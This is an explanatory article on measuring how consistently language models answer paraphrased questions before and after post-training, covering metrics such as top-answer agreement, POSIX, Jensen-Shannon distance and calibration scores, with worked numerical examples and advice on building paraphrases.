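# Consistency of language model answers under paraphrase as a measure of change in post-training

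## What is paraphrase consistency, and why compare it before and after post-training?

Paraphrase consistency is the degree to which a language model gives the same answer to differently worded questions with the same meaning. Researchers measure it by asking a model each question in several wordings and counting how often the answers agree. They can do this for two checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights from different points in its training) to see how the training in between changed the agreement. The earlier checkpoint is usually the base model, which has only been pretrained on text, and the later one comes from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

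*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" has the same meaning as "After Arthur Balfour, who became the British Prime Minister?" A third version, "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?", changes the verb. The right answer is Henry Campbell-Bannerman, who took office in 1905. A plausible wrong answer is H. H. Asquith, who succeeded him. The invented figures below show the most probable answer to each wording, with its probability, for a base model and for three possible results of post-training.

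| Wording | Base model | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who was…" | Campbell-Bannerman, 0.45 | Campbell-Bannerman, 0.80 | Asquith, 0.90 | Campbell-Bannerman, 0.90 |
| "After Arthur Balfour…" | Campbell-Bannerman, 0.50 | Campbell-Bannerman, 0.85 | Asquith, 0.90 | Campbell-Bannerman, 0.90 |
| "Who succeeded…" | Asquith, 0.47 | Campbell-Bannerman, 0.75 | Asquith, 0.90 | Asquith, 0.90 |
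| Pairs that agree | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Results A and B are common shifts, changes that move the answers to all wordings in the same direction. Agreement rises equally in both, although in B the model now names the wrong man. Result C is sharpening, a change that concentrates probability on the answers that were already most likely. The top answers stay the same, so the number that agree does not change, but the model now gives two contradictory answers to different wordings with 90% confidence each.

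The probabilities matter because a language model does not hold one fixed answer per question. For a prompt x it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole answer y is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats every post-training method as an intervention on this distribution. Two common ways to generate text from it are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which for a one-token answer yields the most probable answer. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. For the first wording in the table, greedy decoding would return Campbell-Bannerman every time, whereas sampling from the base model would return him in about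 45 runs out of 100. Sampled answers can therefore disagree even when the wording stays the same.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) shows how much this matters in practice. Parikh gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with those of the others. The most unusual model, Phi-4, scored 5.30 bits, where each additional bit means answers half as likely. Its score fell by 2 bits under greedy decoding, so a good part of its apparent originality came from random sampling.

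### ParaRel, the origin of the measure

The measure goes back to work on whether language models could serve as stores of facts. An earlier test, LAMA, had probed models for facts from the Wikidata database using fill-in-the-blank sentences, with one sentence pattern per relation. A correct completion might therefore show that a model had stored the fact, or only that it could complete that particular sentence. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, added reworded patterns to create ParaRel, which contains 328 patterns for 38 relations. For example, the model has to fill in the channel on which the series *Homeland* "premiered" in one pattern, and the channel on which it "originally aired" in another.

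A relation with n patterns yields n(n−1)/2 pairs, and consistency is the share of pairs for which the model's top answer is the same. (Later researchers devised other scores, which do not always agree with this one.) Elazar and colleagues scored only the 31 relations that allow a single right answer, since a question such as which country borders another can have several. They also let the models choose only among names that occur as answers for the relation, which makes the task easier. The best model, BERT-large, still gave the same top answer for only 61.1% of pairs. It answered 48.1% of the facts correctly under LAMA's original wording, but only 29.5% correctly under every wording.

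BERT and similar models fill in blanks and had not been post-trained to act as assistants. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) applied the test before and after instruction tuning, comparing one base model, LLaMA-7B, with ten versions fine-tuned on different sets of instructions. Most, but not all, of the ten were more consistent than the base model on ParaRel.

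### The stages of post-training

A base model continues text whether or not the continuation makes a good reply. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a large base model completing a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Post-training, which usually has several stages, trains the model to give an answer and then stop.

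Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with desired responses. Lambert says it mainly teaches format and lays the basis for following instructions. The sets of examples are large. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports using 939,104 prompts for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

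Preference training uses judgements of which response is better. In one form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that can already answer questions. They collect people's judgements of its responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The language model then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of responses that score well.

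Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the checkpoint from which training began. The preferences it teaches can come directly from another model rather than a person. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues gathered responses from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. They used the response with the highest average rating as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the rest.

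Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases rewards on a check of the model's answer instead of on preferences. On a mathematics problem, for example, the model receives a reward only if its final answer is correct. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is widely used for this stage, although it can work with other rewards. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the others. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, used groups of eight. If all eight answers receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

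A common order is SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, followed this order for the successor to OLMo 2, but they also trained a variant with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Other developers use different sequences. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by RLVR, using a variant of GRPO and no reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an eight-stage recipe that ends with RLHF, after six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instructions and tool use.

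Comparing only a base model and the finished assistant therefore cannot show whether preference training caused a change. Researchers need checkpoints from between the training stages. Parikh had these for three open models and found that their answers moved most towards those of other models during SFT, while later stages changed little. Few developers publish such checkpoints, so most of what researchers know about consistency across post-training comes from open models of about 1 to 70 billion parameters, and it may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

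### Agreement without a right answer

Unlike accuracy, consistency can be scored without an answer key, as long as the experimenter knows that the questions mean the same thing. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this to evaluate systems whose answers no human can mark. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level, on positions without pawns or castling, then on the same positions rotated or mirrored. Under the rules, these changes cannot alter the outcome, but in rare cases the engine's estimate of a player's winning chances changed by up to 69%. When the two estimates differ, at least one must be wrong, whatever the true value of the position.

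Paraphrase consistency is attractive for questions about values and politics because measuring it doesn't require an agreed answer key. However, if a model supports a policy under one wording and opposes it under another, neither answer is demonstrably false. The disagreement shows only that the model has no position that holds across both wordings. For a request such as "Name a tree", different answers are not a fault.

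If a model answers two wordings of a factual question differently, at least one answer is wrong, but matching answers may both be wrong. Elazar and colleagues tested a dummy system that always names the most frequent answer for a relation, and it was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, for example, wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under three different wordings.

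Post-trained models also make consistent errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected factual errors that post-trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters had made with at least 95% confidence, then drew ten new samples for each question. The models repeated the same false name in 68.4% of cases. The study resampled a single wording rather than paraphrasing it, but it still shows that a model can repeat an answer that is wrong. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) proposes two criteria, that a model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong, because inconsistency is at least a warning sign. By the second criterion, a model gets worse if it becomes more consistent on questions it gets wrong.

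### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

In result C in the table, the answers stayed the same but the model's confidence in them changed. Researchers often measure calibration alongside consistency to capture such changes. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) adopts the definition that a model is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. The confidence may be the probability of the answer's tokens or a figure the model states in words, and a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

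Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence each, and six of them are right. Its confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy 0.6, so the gap is 0.3. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to a whole test. It sorts N answers into groups Bₘ of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

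AUROC, unlike ECE, measures the probability that a confidence signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with 0.5 as chance. In the example every answer carries the same confidence, so AUROC is 0.5. If the model lowers its confidence to 60% on all ten answers, ECE falls to zero, a perfect score, but AUROC stays at 0.5 because the confidence still doesn't distinguish the six right answers from the four wrong ones. If the model instead gives the six right answers 95% confidence and the four wrong ones 85%, AUROC rises to a perfect 1.0, but ECE, computed with groups ten percentage points wide, is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37, worse than at the start.

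AUROC and ECE can also disagree in real systems. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector of misbehaviour in AI systems with a median AUROC of 0.905 across its benchmarks, but its median ECE was 0.168, more than twice the 0.074 that chance variation alone would produce in a perfectly calibrated detector. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Adjusted verbal confidence stayed close to the overall rate of correct answers, which kept ECE low, but it separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

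Researchers nonetheless use "calibration" for both. Cox and colleagues report that sampling across paraphrases improves calibration, which they measure with AUROC, while Huang and colleagues use ECE for the reliability of confidence and report AUROC separately. The choice of measure can determine whether a training stage appears to harm calibration. Post-training often makes token probabilities overconfident, which raises ECE, but a uniform rise in confidence would leave AUROC unchanged.

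### Two readings of a gain in consistency

If a model's answers agree more often across paraphrases after preference training than before, the model may have acquired a stable preference, which is a tendency to favour one answer even when the wording, format and way of asking change. On factual questions, it may instead have gained better knowledge. Another possibility is that training has changed only how the model responds to a prompt's surface form (its wording, format, labels and option order, as distinct from its meaning).

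Post-training could make answers more consistent without adding knowledge. A base model may continue one wording of the Balfour question as a quiz and another as the opening of an essay. Once SFT has trained it to treat both as requests for a short reply, the answers may well agree more often, even if the model has learned nothing new about the subject. The published scores for OLMo 2 are compatible with this. Between the SFT and final checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, the average over ten benchmarks rose from 51.4 to 56.5, but the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, went from 23.6 to 23.2. The 32-billion-parameter model did gain on PopQA, from 35.4 to 37.5, so the pattern does not hold at both sizes. These scores also come from one prompt format, so they cannot show whether the models became better at recalling the same facts when questions were worded differently.

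That last possibility makes the readings harder to tell apart. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what six open models represent internally with what they answer. He trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to tell true statements from false ones, including negated statements. The probes succeeded almost perfectly in every model, base or post-trained, but several base models answered badly, and post-training repaired their answers. On another task, telling human from AI-written German texts, post-training on average made the answers worse, although the probes separated the texts well. Laubrock did not measure agreement across paraphrases, so the parallel is only suggestive. But a model could become more consistent by starting to use information it already represented. That would be neither new knowledge nor just a habit of format, and it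 would count towards the first reading only if the answers still agreed when the labels, the order of the options or the way of asking changed.

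## How is consistency scored, and why do the scores disagree?

A consistency score reduces a model's answers to several wordings of a question to one number, and different scores discard different information. Counting matching answers leaves out how confident the model was, and comparing accuracy leaves out which questions it got right. Comparing probabilities takes confidence into account, but can give a high score to a model that favors no answer over the others. The same change between two checkpoints can therefore raise one score and lower another.

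### Counting matching answers

Top-answer agreement is the share of matching pairs that Elazar and colleagues computed for ParaRel. With n wordings, where aᵢ is the top answer to wording i:

top-answer agreement = (number of pairs with aᵢ = aⱼ) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) gets one figure per model on ParaRel by averaging over the facts within each relation and then over the relations. A relation with few facts therefore counts as much as one with many.

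Other ways of counting give different numbers for the same answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to four wordings of a question and "no" to the fifth. Six of the ten pairs of answers match, so top-answer agreement is 0.60. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also reports the mode share, the proportion of wordings that receive the most common answer, which here is 0.80. It also measures the chance that two independently drawn paraphrases receive different answers, which here is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32 and implies agreement of 0.68. This is higher than 0.60 because the same paraphrase can be drawn twice, which always counts as a match.

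*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a stricter score, the share of questions that get identical answers under every prompt template. The example question would count as a failure. Adding wordings can lower this score but never raise it, so scores are not comparable between studies that use different numbers of wordings.

All these counts require a program to detect when two answers are the same. That is easy for "yes" and "no", but "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) keeps the pairwise formula but replaces the test for identical text with a function that checks whether two answers agree in meaning. It tries four functions, including a paraphrase detector and a test of whether one answer contradicts the other.

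*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups answers by meaning before scoring them. Two answers go into the same group if a second model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. In the paper's example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability, is 0.94 for the three strings but 0.33 once the two forms of "Paris" share a group. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand and found that the second model was correct about 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. If post-training makes answers longer or changes their style, grouping errors could shift a consistency score even if the answers' meaning stays the same.

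### Accuracy spread and the flips it hides

Many studies of prompt sensitivity do not compare answers at all. They compute the model's accuracy under each wording and report how much it varies. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses the standard deviation:

accuracy spread = standard deviation of (A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ)

Here Aᵢ is the accuracy on the whole test under prompt i. When the prompts paraphrase a task instruction, this is instruction sensitivity. Calculating it requires an answer key or another way to grade responses, and it shows how much a benchmark result depends on the prompt.

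However, the spread can be low even when the answers change. Suppose a model gets only questions 1 and 2 of a four-question test right under one wording, and only questions 3 and 4 right under another. Its accuracy is 50% both times, so the spread is zero, even though every answer changed.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, avoid this cancellation by comparing prompts one question at a time. Their score for a question is the average difference in performance over all pairs of prompts:

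S = average over pairs of |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)|

Y(p) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a grade between 0 and 1 for an open-ended response. The PromptSensiScore is the average of S over all questions. Twelve prompts form 66 pairs. If one answer is wrong, 11 pairs differ and S is 11/66, or 0.17. If three are wrong, 27 pairs differ and S is 27/66, or 0.41.

Flips that cancel also occur in much more recent models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before benchmark questions and measured the change in accuracy on each one. They averaged the changes while ignoring their direction:

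instability = (1/N) × Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant context to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the overall accuracy of Grok 4.20 rose by only 0.1 percentage points, but its instability was 5.4 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro the figures were 0.2 and 4.8. Random sampling alone would produce some instability, since absolute values cannot cancel, so they estimated this amount from repeated answers without the added context and subtracted it. Gains and losses on different questions can cancel in the same way when questions are paraphrased.

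*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves a related bound for multiple-choice questions with reordered options. It defines the flip rate as the share of questions for which the chosen option changes with the order. Accuracy under any two of the tested orders can differ by at most the flip rate, because a question with a stable answer is either right both times or wrong both times. The same reasoning applies to paraphrases, so a large difference in accuracy means that many answers changed, but many answers can also change with little difference in accuracy.

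### POSIX: how the likelihood of a response changes

Comparing correctness one question at a time still misses some changes. A model that gives the same wrong answer under every wording gets the same score as one that gives a new wrong answer each time. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, raise this objection and propose an index that needs no answer key. For N wordings x₁ to x_N and the model's responses y₁ to y_N, the score for one question is

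ψ = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) )|

The calculation compares the probability of a response under the wording that produced it with its probability under another wording. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 under its own wording and 0.4 under another, the ratio is one half and the term is about 0.69 in natural logarithms. Dividing by Lⱼ, the number of tokens in the response, stops long responses from scoring higher simply because they are long. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the questions in a dataset. A value of 0 means that rewording never changes the probability of a response, and 0.69 means that it typically changes the probability per token by a factor of two.

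Chatterjee and colleagues wanted POSIX to rise when a model gives a larger number of distinct responses, when it spreads its responses more evenly among them, and when the responses differ more in meaning. They also wanted it to reflect changes in confidence when the response text stays the same, which top-answer agreement cannot detect. In their tests on MMLU, another multiple-choice benchmark, POSIX was correlated with all four properties in the expected direction.

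The POSIX index may count a difference between two responses that mean the same thing in different words. It also has no upper limit, so one response that is nearly impossible under the other wordings of the prompt can dominate the average. The index takes a lot of computation, too. Chatterjee and colleagues used an original prompt and 20 variants, which required 420 comparisons between different prompts for every question. Each comparison needs the probability of a response that the model may never have produced under that prompt, so the method is practical mainly for open models. Chatterjee and colleagues found that instruction tuning did not reliably lower the index.

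### Jensen-Shannon distance from a common centre

For questions with a fixed set of answers, researchers can compare the model's full probability distributions over those answers. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) measures the probability of each option under each wording, then finds a common centre for these distributions and calculates how far each lies from it.

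Their measure builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) × log(P(c)/Q(c)), which adds up the differences between two distributions over all answers c. This divergence depends on which distribution comes first and can be infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes both problems by comparing each distribution with M, the midpoint between them:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

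The common centre C is the distribution with the smallest average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the answers to all n wordings. The consistency score is then the average distance from it:

distance from centre = (1/n) × Σᵢ √JS(C, Pᵢ)

Moore and colleagues print the formula without the square root, but their reported maximums imply one. The least consistent model possible on a yes-or-no question is certain of "yes" for half the wordings and certain of "no" for the other half. The centre is then 50% for each answer, and every distribution has a divergence of 0.216 from it in natural logarithms. The square root of that is 0.46, the maximum that Moore and colleagues give for two answers. Their maximum of 0.56 for three answers also matches the square root. The difference matters when comparing studies. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports the square root in some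 tables and warns that distances and divergences are not directly comparable.

Moore and colleagues prefer this measure to the entropy of the top answers because entropy gives two opposite but hesitant answers the same score as two opposite and certain ones. Under their measure, a move from 51% to 49% "yes" counts as almost no inconsistency, while a move from 99% to 1% counts as nearly the maximum. The drawback is that a model with 50% on each answer under every wording gets a perfect score, even though it has no preference between the answers.

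### Variation within and between wordings

When a researcher can only sample answers, two samples may differ because the wording changed or because sampling is random. Cox and colleagues separate the two causes by asking each question in several wordings and taking several samples per wording. For a yes-or-no question with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the total variance splits exactly into two parts:

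p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of "yes" under wording i, and p̄ is the average over wordings. The first term on the right is the variation within a wording, and the second is the variation between wordings. For free text, Cox and colleagues represent each answer as a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar lists, and add up the variances over all the numbers. Unlike a count of distinct answers, this treats two partly similar answers as less different than two unrelated ones.

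Their prompt sensitivity ratio is the share of the total that comes from changing the wording:

ρ = (U_between + ε) / (U_total + 2ε), with ε = 0.0001

The constant ε keeps the ratio defined when there is no variation. A model whose answers don't depend on wording would still score above zero, because averages of a few random samples differ by chance. Cox and colleagues therefore compare ρ with a baseline of 1/nₛ, where nₛ is the number of samples per wording. The baseline is 16.7% with six samples per wording and 50% with two, so ratios from designs with different numbers of samples per wording are not comparable.

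They also tested whether paraphrasing gives a better estimate of a model's uncertainty. They took 1,000 factual questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and spread a fixed number of samples over one or more wordings of each question. They used the total variance of the answers to predict which answers were right. The AUROC figures for GPT-3.5 are averages of five runs.

| Total samples | Wordings × samples per wording | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
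|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 6 | 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 | 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 12 | 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 12 | 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| 12 | 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 12 | 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Spreading the samples across paraphrases helped on both datasets. On TriviaQA, six answers to six wordings predicted correctness slightly better than twelve answers to one wording. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are, also brought gains, but it lowered accuracy, which paraphrasing did not. The benefit of paraphrasing depends on the uncertainty measure. With plain entropy instead of variance, spreading six samples made no real difference on Natural Questions (0.546 against 0.543).

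Cox and colleagues ran the twelve-sample test on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. On TriviaQA, moving from one wording to six raised AUROC from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base model and from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat model. On Natural Questions, the base model stayed at about 0.78, while the chat model rose from 0.681 to 0.731. The chat model also had the higher prompt sensitivity ratio in every design. With two wordings, the ratio on TriviaQA was 38.0% for the chat model and 34.0% for the base model, and on Natural Questions it was 32.1% for the chat model and 25.5% for the base model. They conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording and that post-training may have made it overfit to particular phrasings.

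The AUROC results show that the chat model's answers to a single wording are a poorer guide to its reliability. The ratio is weaker evidence, partly because of the constant ε. If all twelve answers to a question are identical, rewording has had no effect and both variances are zero, but the formula gives ε/2ε, or 50%. With two wordings, the baseline is only 16.7%. If the published ratios are averages over questions, a model that more often gives twelve identical answers will therefore appear more sensitive to wording. The TriviaQA results are consistent with this, since the gap between the two models shrinks from 4.0 points with two wordings to 0.7 with six, where the baseline is also 50%. Sharpening could also raise the ratio, as the worked example below shows. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF.

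Later work separates the sources of variation in other ways. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise from ten runs of one prompt, and the effect of wording from 30 prompt variants at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) adds gaps in knowledge as a third source and estimates them from disagreement among an ensemble of models.

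### A worked example

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether voting should be compulsory, in five wordings that allow only "yes" or "no". Each answer can be described by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". The log-odds are zero when p is 50%, positive when "yes" is more likely and negative when "no" is more likely. The five wordings have log-odds of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2.

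Three kinds of training could then change the model. Sharpening multiplies all the log-odds by 5. A common shift adds 1.5 to each of them. Flattening, the reverse of sharpening, divides them all by 10. The probabilities of "yes" become:

| Wording | Original | Sharpened | Common shift | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.982 | 0.909 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.924 | 0.881 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.574 | 0.818 | 0.858 | 0.507 |
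| 4 | 0.525 | 0.622 | 0.832 | 0.502 |
| 5 | 0.450 | 0.269 | 0.786 | 0.495 |

In the original model, "yes" is the top answer to four of the five wordings, so six of the ten pairs match and top-answer agreement is 0.60. Sampled answers to two wordings agree if both are "yes" or both are "no". For wordings 1 and 2, the probability of agreement is 0.690 × 0.622 + 0.310 × 0.378 = 0.55, and the average over all ten pairs is 0.51. The mean probability of "yes" is 0.572, and the five probabilities differ from it by 0.118, 0.050, 0.002, −0.047 and −0.122. The average squared difference is 0.0067, so the standard deviation is 0.08.

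These are the results of the same calculations for the other models, along with the remaining scores. The share of variance between wordings is the value Cox and colleagues' ratio would have with unlimited samples and no added constant.

| Score | Better if | Original | Sharpened | Common shift | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-answer agreement | higher | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | higher | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
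| Standard deviation of probabilities | lower | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance from centre | lower | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.04 | below 0.01 |
| POSIX | lower | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Share of variance between wordings | lower | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |

Sharpening leaves top-answer agreement unchanged, raises sampled agreement and worsens every other score. Sampled agreement rises because four wordings already favoured "yes" and now produce it more reliably. Wording 5 moves the other way, and its chance of agreeing with wording 1 falls from 0.48 to 0.28. If the wordings had split more evenly between "yes" and "no", sharpening would have lowered sampled agreement too. POSIX rises most in absolute terms, and just over half of its new value comes from the single "no", which has become very improbable under the other wordings.

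Lowering the sampling temperature has the same effect as sharpening. With two possible answers, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T, so sampling the original model at 0.2 gives exactly the sharpened probabilities. A researcher who sampled two checkpoints at different temperatures could therefore find a difference that training did not cause.

The common shift improves all six scores in the table without making the model less sensitive to wording. In log-odds, the five wordings are exactly as far apart as before, with a gap of 1.0 between the highest and the lowest. Agreement becomes perfect because all five have moved away from the point where the top answer changes. The probabilities are also closer together because they are nearer to 1, where the same difference in log-odds makes a smaller difference in probability.

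A shared shift also need not reflect a view about voting, since a model that has learned to answer "yes" to everything would produce the same numbers. That model would also answer "yes" if asked whether voting should be voluntary, but none of the six scores can detect this because each uses only wordings with the same meaning.

The flattened model scores as more consistent than the shifted one on all four measures of distance or variance, although it barely favours either answer. Its top-answer agreement is 0.60, the same as in the original, and two sampled answers agree only about half the time, as expected by chance. A checkpoint that moved towards 50% on every question would therefore show a large gain in consistency on the Jensen-Shannon distance while losing any preference it had between the answers.

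Zhuo and colleagues report that on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, three models were least sensitive to the prompt on the questions where they were most confident. This does not conflict with the sharpening column, because it compares different questions for the same model. A question with high confidence usually has log-odds far from zero under every prompt, so rewording rarely changes the answer. Sharpening raises confidence without moving the log-odds for any wording across zero, so it does not prevent any flips.

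### Which scores to report together

Ok and colleagues show how a single score can mislead when researchers compare methods for reducing a model's bias towards certain option letters. A common score, the standard deviation of how often a model picks each letter, is the product of two quantities if every option appears equally often in every position:

standard deviation of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

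Positional skew measures how unevenly the changing answers are spread across the option letters. The same score can therefore come from many flips with a mild skew or a few flips with a strong one. Ok and colleagues compared two methods across 41 checkpoints and 12 benchmarks. One corrects for the letters the model picks too often, and the other combines its answers to each ordering of the options and the reverse ordering. Both roughly halved how much accuracy depended on the letter of the correct option. Only the second made answers flip less often, by about a third, partly because they settled on the same wrong option. The researchers recommend reporting the flip rate and the skew along with accuracy.

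Paraphrase studies need a similar combination of scores. Top-answer agreement measures how often the answer changes. For factual questions, it should be reported with accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly under every wording. For questions without a right answer, the share of "yes" answers can replace accuracy, because it reveals a general drift towards "yes". A study that reports accuracy spread should also report the share of individual questions on which the answer changed.

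For yes-or-no questions where token probabilities are available, the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds across wordings are especially informative. Together they distinguish all three changes in the worked example, which no single score in the table can do. They start at 0.30 and 0.34. Sharpening multiplies both by 5, to 1.50 and 1.70, flattening divides both by 10, and the common shift raises the mean to 1.80 but leaves the standard deviation at 0.34. A Jensen-Shannon distance or POSIX value is easier to interpret alongside the model's average confidence, because a low value may mean only that the probabilities are nearly flat.

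If a researcher can obtain only sampled text, the best measure to use alongside agreement between different wordings is agreement between repeated samples for the same wording. In the original model, two samples agree with probability 0.52 if they come from the same wording and 0.51 if they come from different wordings. After sharpening, these figures are 0.73 and 0.57, so most of the gain in reliability disappears when the wording changes. After the common shift, both are about 0.75.

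## How can two checkpoints be compared fairly?

A fair comparison uses the same questions, wordings and rule for interpreting answers with both checkpoints, and includes an estimate of how much their scores could differ by chance. This is difficult with a base model and an assistant because they respond to different kinds of prompt and produce different kinds of text. An apparent gain in consistency can therefore come from the prompt format, or from a program that extracts one model's answers incorrectly.

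### Writing paraphrases and checking their meaning

A small change of wording can change which answers are right. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) used two language models to write nine variants of each of 11,469 quiz questions. The expected answer to one question, about the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, is Khartoum. One variant used "geographical location" instead of "city", and Llama 3.1 answered "Sudan's confluence". This answer counts as both an error and an inconsistency, although it fits the new question reasonably well. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measurement, treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different measuring instrument.

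The flawed variant can make the comparison unfair even when both checkpoints receive it. If post-training makes a model respond more precisely to the difference between a city and a location, that improvement would lower its consistency score.

Some kinds of rewording fail more often than others. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 paraphrase sentences from BBQ, a test of social bias, in five specified ways. Annotators checked 4,452 paraphrases for meaning, for naturalness and for whether the model had made only the requested change. When the models were asked to switch between active and passive voice, only about 33% of GPT-4o's attempts and 39% of DeepSeek's were valid. More than half of the errors were departures from the instruction, such as an added synonym, so many rejected sentences may still have had the right meaning. Agreement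 between annotators also varied with the kind of rewording. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.92 for DeepSeek's changes of preposition but 0.16 for its synonyms.

Chataigner and colleagues then built an automatic filter from a similarity score, a measure of fluency and some grammatical rules. Among the paraphrases that passed, annotators had approved 93% of those in formal style but only 43% of the voice changes. If no paraphrase passed, the researchers kept the original sentence. Doing this in a consistency test would compare a prompt with itself and inflate the score, so dropping the question is safer.

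Human review is slower but more dependable. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) notes that agreement between annotators was 95.5% for the hand-curated paraphrases of Elazar and colleagues. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes behaviour, used a separate model to write six paraphrases of each question from a checklist, and each paraphrase was reviewed before use.

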